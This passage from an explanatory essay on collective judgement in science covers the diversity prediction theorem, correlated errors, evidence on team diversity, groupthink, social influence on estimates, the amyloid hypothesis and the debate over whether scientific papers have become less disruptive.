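$$g_i - t = (g_i - m) + (m - t)$$

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term vanishes, because the distances of the guesses from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

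$$(m - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - m)^2$$

A crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their guesses. Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 130. Their average is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 367. The guesses are 20, 0 and 20 away from 110, so the diversity is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or 267. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity, or 367 − 267 = 100.

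The squared error of the average guess is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever their guesses differ. The average guess can still be worse than the best member's. In the example, it was 10 away from the truth, the same distance as two of the three people.

The theorem also doesn't mean that adding diversity always helps. If the third person guesses 160 instead of 130, diversity rises from 267 to 867, but the average individual error rises from 367 to 1,267 and the crowd's error from 100 to 400. If the third person guesses 100, diversity falls to 67 and the crowd is exactly right. A wild guess increases both diversity and average individual error, so it helps only if it pulls the crowd's average towards the truth, as it would if the others were all wrong in the opposite direction.

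### What shared mistakes cost

Whether people's mistakes cancel out depends on how far they make the same ones. Suppose there are *n* judges whose errors average out to zero in the long run. Each judge has the same expected squared error, σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that one judge's error tells you nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always err together. The expected squared error of the judges' average is then

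$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The first term in the numerator comes from each judge's own error and the second from the *n*(*n* − 1) pairings of one judge with another. If the judges were independent, the answer would be σ²/*n*. Correlated judges are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

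For 100 judges with a correlation of 0.6, this is 100 / 60.4, or about 1.7. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Number of judges | Worth, if r = 0 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of even 0.1, the average of a thousand judgments is slightly less accurate than the average of ten independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI models, since researchers have found that models' errors are correlated.

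The formula also shows how less correlated errors can make up for lower individual ability. Ten excellent judges who trained together might each have an expected squared error of 100, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. Their average would then have an expected squared error of 64. Ten weaker judges with different training might each have an expected squared error of 200, but if the correlation between their errors were only 0.1, their average would have an expected squared error of 38.

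All this assumes that the judges don't share a bias. If a whole field uses a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, averaging more readings makes the result more precise, but it will still be two degrees too high.

### Evidence from real teams

The effects in real teams are much smaller than the models might suggest. The largest review, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* by Wallrich and colleagues (2024), is a meta-analysis that pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the results were known, so the findings could not influence whether the work was published.

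Wallrich and colleagues looked separately at demographic diversity (such as age, sex and ethnicity), job-related diversity (such as education and occupation) and cognitive diversity. Each had a positive average correlation with team performance, but all were below 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that a team with above-average diversity had about a 53% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex tasks and for tasks that needed creativity or innovation, such as research, but few were substantial under any conditions.

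Earlier meta-analyses found a clearer difference between kinds of diversity. Horwitz and Horwitz (*The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes*, 2007) found that task-related diversity was associated with better performance, while demographic diversity was not significantly associated with it. Bell and colleagues (*Getting Specific about Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships*, 2011) found that team performance had small positive relationships with a mix of professional functions and small negative ones with diversity in race and sex.

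Part of that difference may come from who rated the teams. In *Defying Conventional Wisdom* (2012), van Dijk and colleagues found that demographically diverse teams did worse when outside leaders rated their performance, but not when it was measured more objectively.

These averages don't refute Hong and Page, whose claim is about what can happen under certain conditions. Most of the pooled studies compare existing teams, and managers may give their most varied teams the hardest work. An average near zero can also hide large benefits in some teams and large harms in others. But the evidence doesn't support expecting a team to improve much simply because it is more varied.

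### Are some groups generally smarter?

Researchers have also tested whether a group's performance depends mainly on its members' ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor in individual IQ tests.

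This factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. It was more closely related to how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes, how evenly they took turns speaking, and the proportion of women, apparently because the women scored higher on reading emotions. If this is correct, a director who hires the ten most intelligent applicants may not get the most effective team.

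Other researchers have disputed both the factor and its causes. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed existing data and found little support for a general factor. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported three new studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no detectable difference. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, 2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people and again found a general factor, which depended more on how a group worked together than on its members' individual skill.

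The size of the pooled sample counts in favour of a general factor, but Bates and Gupta's result makes it hard to believe that members' ability matters little. None of these studies tests variety directly. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (2019), by Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues, comes closest, measuring how differently team members take in and organise information. Collective intelligence was highest in moderately diverse teams and lower in teams whose members were very alike or very different.

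### Coordination and trust

The simulated searchers never misunderstand one another. When one gets stuck, the next continues from the same spot, and they all agree on which of two spots is higher. Hong and Page acknowledge that real groups whose members have different backgrounds often have more conflict, more trouble communicating, and less trust and respect. A physicist and a biologist may disagree about whether a result is an improvement.

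*Unraveling the Effects of Cultural Diversity in Teams* (2010), Stahl and colleagues' meta-analysis of 108 studies covering more than 10,000 teams, found that culturally diverse teams were more creative and had more satisfied members, but were less cohesive and had more conflict over the task. These opposite effects could help explain why the overall correlation with performance is so small.

Hong and Page suggest a way to keep more of the benefit. They distinguish perspectives, the ways people represent a problem, from heuristics, the ways they search for a solution. People who share a perspective can easily understand one another's solutions even when they search differently, so a firm might hire people with similar perspectives and varied heuristics. For example, a laboratory could hire chemists who all think in terms of molecular structure but use different methods, such as simulation,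 synthesis and spectroscopy.

A field can also have variety between teams instead of within them. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated networks of people who differ in ability or in knowledge. Networks did best when people of different abilities worked side by side. When people differed in knowledge, networks did better in the long run if people worked near others who knew the same things, because this kept the network as a whole more varied. If the same is true of science, a field of specialised laboratories could stay varied for longer than one in which every laboratory covers a little of everything.

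## Does groupthink explain missed discoveries?

A diverse team gains little from its diversity if members who notice a problem keep quiet. The best-known explanation for such silence is groupthink, a theory that the American psychologist Irving Janis presented in 1971 and developed in books in 1972 and 1982. Janis used the word for the way people think when members of a close-knit group want so badly to agree that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. People now also use the theory to explain why scientists overlooked an idea that later proved right, but Janis based it on a few decisions by American presidents and military commanders.

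### Janis's theory

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) summarises the cases Janis studied. In 1941 Admiral Kimmel and his advisers concentrated on training and neglected the defence of Pearl Harbor, despite warnings of a Japanese attack. President Truman's group sent troops into North Korea in 1950, President Kennedy's group approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and President Johnson's group escalated the Vietnam War. Janis compared these with two decisions that turned out well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In his 1982 book he added President Nixon's cover-up of the Watergate burglary, which he considered the best example of groupthink.

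In Janis's account, groupthink is more likely when a group is cohesive, cut off from outside opinion, led by someone who promotes a favourite option, and without a methodical way of making decisions. He later added members who think alike, high stress from outside threats, and low self-esteem to these causes. Under these conditions members look for agreement, which produces eight symptoms. They believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype opponents. They censor their own doubts, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who disagrees, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who doubted the Bay of Pigs plan, later regretted having said so little in the meetings.

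Groupthink leads to a poor decision process. According to The Psychologist, the group discusses only a few options, ignores new information about the risks of its choice, makes little use of experts and prepares no backup plan.

### How the theory fared

The theory of groupthink became far more popular than the evidence for it warranted. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) lists decisions that people have attributed to groupthink, including Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, the marketing of the drug thalidomide and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Yet Esser found hundreds of publications that cited the theory and only tens that tested it.

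Many of the tests used historical cases. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for signs of a poor decision process, and found that crises with more signs had worse outcomes for the United States. This supports the last step of the theory, but careless decisions could turn out badly whether or not the group was trying too hard to agree.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested more of the theory in 1992. They took ten cases, rated the group dynamics that historians described in each, and compared the ratings with an ideal pattern of groupthink. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his own cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the historians knew how each decision ended and may have described groups that failed as closed-minded. Among the proposed causes, the researchers found support only for faults in the organisation's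 structure and procedures. Cohesiveness, which Janis had put at the centre of the theory, had no detectable effect, and neither did a stressful situation.

Laboratory tests avoid this problem, but Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues judged in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that such tests had given groupthink theory only weak support. In their own first experiment, however, they produced the poor decisions Janis described by giving groups a label to increase cohesion and threatening members' self-esteem. An earlier review by Park (1990) found that most studies supported only some of the theory's predictions.

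Critics also object to the theory's construction. McGraw Hill's textbook site quotes Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt, who in 1980 called the theory "a grab-bag of phenomena" that happened to occur together in six cases. *Organizational Tonypandy* (Fuller and Aldag, 1998) calls the whole experience with groupthink an "unfortunate episode" in research on group problem-solving. Esser valued the ideas the theory had inspired but acknowledged that most had not been tested.

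The theory is also an awkward fit for science. A cabinet meets in one room, has one leader and must decide by a certain date, while a scientific field has hundreds of laboratories that can each decide differently. Some of Janis's conditions could still apply to a field, particularly isolation from outsiders, leaders who promote one view and members who think alike. Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and found that these three conditions were the best predictors of groupthink. But to explain how conformity might spread through a field, we need evidence about people who see one another's conclusions without meeting as a group.

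### Seeing other people's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in groups of 12, in separate cubicles, and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for each estimate close to the truth. For two questions they saw no one else's answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everyone's estimates.

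The first estimates varied widely, and a few were enormous. The true number of murders was 198, but the ordinary average of the guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives very large guesses less weight. It was 174.

Estimates converged when students could see the others' answers, but the groups' collective error hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues also scored how close the truth was to the middle of each group's estimates. The score ran from 6, when the truth fell between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it fell outside the group's whole range. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point, and the students became more confident. An official who consulted such a group would hear similar answers from twelve fairly confident people and could easily mistake this for strong evidence.

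But the students' individual guesses became more accurate on average. By the diversity prediction theorem, if a crowd's guesses become less diverse and its error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. The group did lose the variety that would have shown an outsider how uncertain the answer was.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked whether the result depends on who sees whose answers. They recruited people online and had groups of 40 estimate things like the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered once alone and then had two chances to revise. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In 13 centralised groups, one central person saw the average of the other 39, who each saw only that person's answer. In eight control groups,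 people saw no one else's answers.

The table gives the error of each group's average, in standard deviations of the first answers:

| What members saw | Error at first | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's answers | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, who pulled the average towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, who pulled it away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

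In the decentralised groups, the answers became much more alike, but the group average still improved in 12 of the 13 groups. Becker and colleagues attribute this to people whose first answers were further from the truth, who tended to revise them more than others did, even when both had seen answers equally far from their own.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 110 and 150, which average 120. If each person moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 110, 115 and 135, and the average is still 120. If the first person, who is right, doesn't move but the others do, the average falls to about 117. But suppose the first two people see only the guess of 150, while the person who made it sees both of theirs. If everyone moves halfway to the average of the guesses they see, the guesses become 125, 130 and 127.5, and the average rises to 127.5.

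Putting the most accurate person in the middle would therefore help if anyone could identify that person in advance. Nobody could in these tasks, because people who were accurate on one kind of question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another (correlations of about 0.03 and 0.04).

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how centralised a network is and how the first estimates are distributed. People in these experiments were making estimates, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Wrong theories of a disease do not average out to a right one, so a scientific field that converges too early may lose more than these groups did.

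### The amyloid hypothesis

Critics of Alzheimer's research say that one school of thought held a similar central position in the field. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques, clumps made largely of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed in *Science* that the build-up of amyloid starts the disease and leads to tangles of another protein (tau), the death of brain cells and dementia.

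Genetics gave researchers good reasons to believe this. People who inherit certain mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid develop Alzheimer's unusually young. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and most have plaques by middle age. In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a rare variant of the same gene that reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease.

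Critics say the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease then crowded out its rivals. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the health news site *STAT*. Researchers who worked on other explanations, such as infection or inflammation, said that supporters of the hypothesis had for decades influenced which papers leading journals published, which projects won grants and who got jobs. Meanwhile, drug after drug against amyloid failed to slow the disease. In 2024 *Nature* retracted a much-cited 2006 paper on a particular form of amyloid because its images had been manipulated, although the genetic case for the hypothesis did not depend on that paper.

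Then two antibodies that remove amyloid from the brain produced better results. In 2022 Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported a trial of lecanemab in which 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Both groups got worse, but those on the drug declined by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on the placebo. In 2023 John Sims and colleagues reported a trial of donanemab with 1,736 people. Among those with low or medium levels of tau, the drug slowed decline by about 35% on the trial's main scale. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and many doctors doubt that patients would notice such a small benefit.

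These results partly support the hypothesis. Removing amyloid slows the disease, so the field's decades of work on it were not simply a mistake. But patients continue to decline after most of their plaques are gone, which suggests that amyloid is only part of the explanation or that treatment starts too late.

The trials can't show whether too many people worked on amyloid. In Kitcher's model, the last few researchers to join a crowded hypothesis add almost nothing, even when the hypothesis is true. The field could therefore have been right to favour amyloid and still have had too few people working on infection, inflammation or tau. To show that it did, critics would need to know how promising the alternatives looked at the time and how many good proposals reviewers turned down. Interviews with the scientists who were turned down can suggest that reviewers rejected good proposals, but not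 how often.

### When a star scientist dies

A better test needs many fields and a way to estimate what would have happened in them otherwise. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

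They defined each star's subfields with an algorithm that finds papers on similar subjects from their wording and keywords. They then compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars had not died. The two sets had similar trends until the deaths.

Afterwards, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decrease. These figures exclude the star's own papers, so the loss of those papers doesn't explain the fall.

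The newcomers were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than the star's established competitors. They worked on its central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite it didn't increase. The new work also drew on more recent research and was unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers that eventually ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

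These papers didn't usually overturn what the subfield believed. Azoulay and colleagues measured whether later researchers who cited the new papers stopped citing earlier work, and found no sign of radical disruption. Planck's remark fits the results only loosely, because the deaths opened subfields to new ideas without necessarily removing a false theory.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away to avoid competing with someone so accomplished, not because the stars controlled money or journals. After the deaths of the more highly cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 13%, compared with about 4% after the deaths of the other stars. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited a journal.

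Collaborators may also have kept outsiders out more directly, through their influence over funding. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% when few of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, and didn't rise when many had. Outsiders also entered a subfield less often when its researchers worked on very similar topics. But Azoulay and colleagues caution that these comparisons are correlations, and several differences are not statistically significant.

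Newcomers didn't publish more overall, so their extra papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields, and nobody knows what those subfields lost. A dominant scientist may also help a new subfield by giving it shared methods and assumptions.

### Conformity or deterrence?

Because most stars' deaths had little to do with the state of their subfields, this study gives the strongest evidence that one person's dominance can narrow a field. But the outsiders who stayed away may have had a different idea all along and judged that pursuing it against a famous rival wasn't worth the risk to their careers. That is almost the reverse of groupthink, in which insiders suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Encouraging people to speak up in meetings, a remedy for groupthink, won't help a scientist who has already chosen to work on something else.

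Agreement alone is not evidence of conformity either. Doctors who ignored bacteria as a cause of ulcers had treatments for excess acid that seemed to work, and amyloid researchers had genetic evidence for their hypothesis. To show that conformity misled a field, one would need evidence that its members believed something different before they learned what their colleagues thought. Lorenz et al. and Becker et al. could measure this because everyone in their experiments answered alone first. Scientists rarely write down such a first answer, and by the time they publish, they have usually read one another's papers for years.

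## How narrow was research before generative AI?

Published papers at least show what scientists chose to work on, and studies of millions of them have found that scientists do not often try something new. This was true long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so any claim that AI has narrowed research has to take it as the starting point.

### Repeating known links

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied biomedical chemistry using 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. They built a network that links any two chemicals appearing in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links.

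An article can add to this network by introducing a chemical that nobody has studied before, which Foster and colleagues call a jump. It can also link two known chemicals for the first time, or repeat a published link. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps.

These shares hardly changed over the 25 years, even though untried links grew from about 22 times the number of known links in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Most untried links are surely not worth trying, as Foster and colleagues accept. But if scientists had been choosing from everything open to them, the share of new links should have risen.

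The method exaggerates the repetition somewhat. It counts an article as a repeat even if it asks a new question about two familiar chemicals. Failed projects usually go unpublished, and attempts at new links probably fail more often, so scientists probably tried new links more than 14.2% of the time. Some repeats are useful checks on earlier results.

*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) examined three decades of discoveries about how proteins and genes interact in baker's yeast. Researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. But they also tended to study the important subjects first, and the most popular subjects changed more often than chance would predict.

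In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated science as a series of experiments that uncover a network of chemical links. They found that biomedical scientists mostly explored the neighbourhood of central, well-studied molecules. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), they then tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer, looking for those that needed the fewest experiments.

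Real scientists grew more conservative as their field matured, while the most efficient strategies in a simulation took more risks. Staying close to central molecules works well in a young field, where almost any experiment reveals something. Later the nearby links run out, and it becomes more efficient to look further away. Publishing failed experiments also speeds up discovery in the simulation, since nobody then repeats them. The simulation scores strategies by how fast they uncover links, so it doesn't show how much faster medicine would have produced useful treatments.

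### What the risk earns

Scientists have a good reason to be cautious. Foster and colleagues calculated how many citations each kind of article received in its first three years, and then how often a riskier project would have to succeed to earn as many citations on average as a safe one:

| Kind of article | Average citations | Success rate needed, relative to a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 100% |
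| Adds a link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| Adds a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

The last column is the first row's citations divided by each row's, so 8.38 / 12.90 gives 65%. If safe projects lead to a publication 80% of the time, a project on a new chemical has to do so 52% of the time to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think real success rates are lower than this, which would make repetition the sensible choice for anyone who wants citations. This is plausible, but the argument depends on how often projects fail, and they had no data on failed projects.

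Some scientists take the risk anyway, perhaps for the prizes. Foster and colleagues studied articles by 7,594 winners of 137 awards in biomedicine and chemistry, and found that winners introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did. They suggest that occasional gambles for fame explain the observed amount of risk-taking. But prize-winners may just be better at choosing risks, or luckier.

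The most successful papers, however, are usually not the most unconventional ones. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals, it compared the number of papers that cited both with the number expected if citations were shuffled at random. The difference, in standard deviations, is the pair's z-score. Conventional pairings have high z-scores and unusual ones have negative z-scores.

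*New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) gives examples of common and unusual pairings of cited journals. A review by the virologist David Baltimore cited *Virology* together with a biochemistry journal, a very common pairing with a z-score of 51. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA cited the *Journal of Geophysical Research* together with the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, an unusual pairing with a z-score of −26.7.

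Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with a very conventional base and a few unusual pairings were twice as likely as others to become highly cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add such pairings. Most papers had a conventional base, as indicated by a high median z-score. A follow-up chapter, *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, reports that in the 1980s and 1990s more than half of all papers had a median above 64, and fewer than 4% had one below zero. A body of research can therefore look overwhelmingly conventional and still be productive, as long as some papers include unusual pairings.

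### How reviewers and early readers treat novelty

Scientists usually need a grant before they can try something new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition for medical research at a leading American university. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

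Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because experts can see more ways for a familiar kind of project to fail. We can be fairly confident about the effect of expertise because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random. The result on novelty is less certain, since novelty can't be randomly assigned and the most novel proposals may have been weaker in other ways. The researchers think the reviewers had trouble judging unfamiliar ideas.

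Journals and readers are also slow to reward novelty. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles from 2001 across all fields and found that only about 11% cited a pair of journals no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited in their first few years, but more likely to be among the top 1% by citations in the long run. They tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and much of their eventual recognition came from other fields.

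This seems to conflict with Foster and colleagues, who found that new links brought more citations within three years, but the studies measure different things. In Foster's study, about one chemical link in seven was new, while the delay Wang and colleagues found applies mainly to a small group of papers with the most distant combinations. Modestly novel work may be cited quickly, and extremely novel work only after a long time. A young researcher whose contract comes up for renewal after five years can't wait for those late citations, and a committee that counts recent citations will reward modest novelty.

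Funding and citations are not the only deterrents. Outsiders also avoided subfields that a star scientist dominated, as Azoulay and colleagues found.

### Why large fields settle on old papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found signs that larger fields concentrate their attention, even though more scientists should mean more approaches. In Kitcher's model, larger communities gain more from dividing their effort.

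"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As electrical and electronic engineering grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper had a smaller chance of ever joining it.

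Chu and Evans's explanation is that nobody can read 100,000 papers, so overwhelmed researchers and reviewers fall back on well-known work and relate each new paper to it. A new idea then competes with thousands of others for attention and rarely gets enough to become established. In *A crowded frontier*, Evans argues that the rapid circulation of results has crowded scientists onto one frontier, where they imagine the same combinations of ideas.

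Growth may not be the only cause, because fields usually grow as they get older, and older fields may have better reasons to rely on a few foundational papers. Citations to a classic paper can also be a formality, so laboratories that all cite the same paper might be working on different problems.

### Have papers become less disruptive?

In their widely reported 2023 paper, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that new work was less and less likely to push science in a new direction. Disruptiveness differs from variety, since a field could have many rival approaches that all build on earlier work. But if the claim is right, science was already losing some of its capacity for change decades before scientists had chatbots.

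The claim rests on the CD index, where the letters stand for consolidation and disruption. To score a paper, you look at the papers that other scientists publish in the next five years and sort them into groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

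The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it but none of the work it built on, as if it had made that work obsolete. If six later papers cite the paper but not its references, four cite both, and 30 cite only the references, the score is (6 − 4) / 40, or 0.05.

In the 2023 study, the average score fell by about 90% or more between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 for social science papers and from 0.36 to 0 for physical science papers. The Trump administration cited the study in its plan to restructure American research funding (Curry and Waltman, *Disruption eruption*, 2026).

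### The missing references

If the database lost the reference list of the paper in the example, no later paper would count as citing those references, so *B* and *R* would be zero and the score would rise from 0.05 to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that this happened on a large scale. The 2023 data included 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, about 4% of the total, but a bug in the plotting software had left them out of a chart of the scores. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers from the data, the decline almost disappeared.

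In a different database, SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with a disruption score of 1 had no recorded references. Of 100 such papers opened at random, 93 did have references. Older records are more often missing references, which makes older papers look more disruptive. On this account, the well-known decline in disruptiveness reflects better record-keeping.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data were much worse than their own. They estimate that a fifth of the SciSciNet sample is non-research material such as editorials, obituaries, reviews and books, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Captain Underpants children's books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, they found 48 in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly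 there. Some important papers really do cite nothing, such as Dennis Gabor's on the invention of holography.

The reply weakens the critics' evidence about missing references in the original data. It doesn't show how many of the 972,161 papers really lacked references, and outsiders can't easily check because Web of Science is closed. Curry and Waltman blame much of the confusion on the closed data and the three years *Nature* took to publish the exchange.

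Park and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the critics' adjustment for papers without references, and still found a fall of 0.082. They stress its high statistical significance, but almost any difference would be significant with 22 million papers, so the size of the fall is more informative. Because most scores are near zero, the fall is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. It is only about a fifth of the fall of 0.36 to 0.48 in the original averages, though this comparison is rough because the smaller figure also accounts for other changes.

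Both sides may be partly right. Most of the dramatic fall probably came from papers without recorded references, but a smaller decline remains when those papers are set aside. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, says that "almost the entire decline" disappears, but the critics' paper, published in *Nature* in August 2026, has a more modest title than its 2024 draft, stating that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, calls the remaining decline large.

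### A score that falls by itself

Growth in publishing also distorts the index. Scientists now publish more papers and list more references in each one, so any given reference gets cited more often. In the example, if the number of later papers that cite only the references rises from 30 to 90, the score drops from 0.05 to 0.02, though the paper is just as original as before. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index falls over time for this reason. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Their data start in 1995, though, after most of the reported fall.

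Park, Leahey and Funk point to the many other studies that agree with them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two others, counts 105 studies, and the large majority report a decline. But many of these studies apply the same kind of index to overlapping databases, so they would share its faults, and together they provide much weaker evidence than 105 independent studies would.

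The studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. One, based on the wording of American patents, found that their disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others found declines among car models, mobile phones, Japanese woodblock prints and recordings of Brazilian forró music. This is an odd mix, and new phones may differ less from old ones only because phones are a mature product. Still, these studies make it unlikely that bad reference data explain the whole decline.

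There are exceptions, with disruptiveness rising in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014, and in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. Researchers studying AI's effect on science therefore have to choose carefully which fields to compare, because the fields that adopted AI first may already have been following a different trend.

One of the listed studies, covering 41 million papers, suggests a less pessimistic reading of the decline. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This suggests that science still produces as many breakthroughs as it used to, along with far more ordinary work. That is still a poor result for a much larger number of scientists, and it fits Chu and Evans's worry that new ideas go unnoticed among so many papers.

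Funk himself is ambivalent about such measures. In an interview quoted by Curry (2026) in *Meta Morsels 3*, he says citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", meaning ideas and knowledge.

### What happened when journals went online

People accused earlier technologies of narrowing science before generative AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, journals moved online, and scientists who had leafed through printed volumes in a library began to search by keyword.

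*Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) examined 34 million articles and when each journal's issues went online. As more issues came online, scientists cited newer articles and fewer distinct ones, and concentrated more of their citations on a few journals and articles. Evans argued that leafing through printed journals had made researchers notice things they weren't looking for, while online searching is more efficient but leads them quickly to the prevailing opinion. People now make a very similar argument about chatbots.

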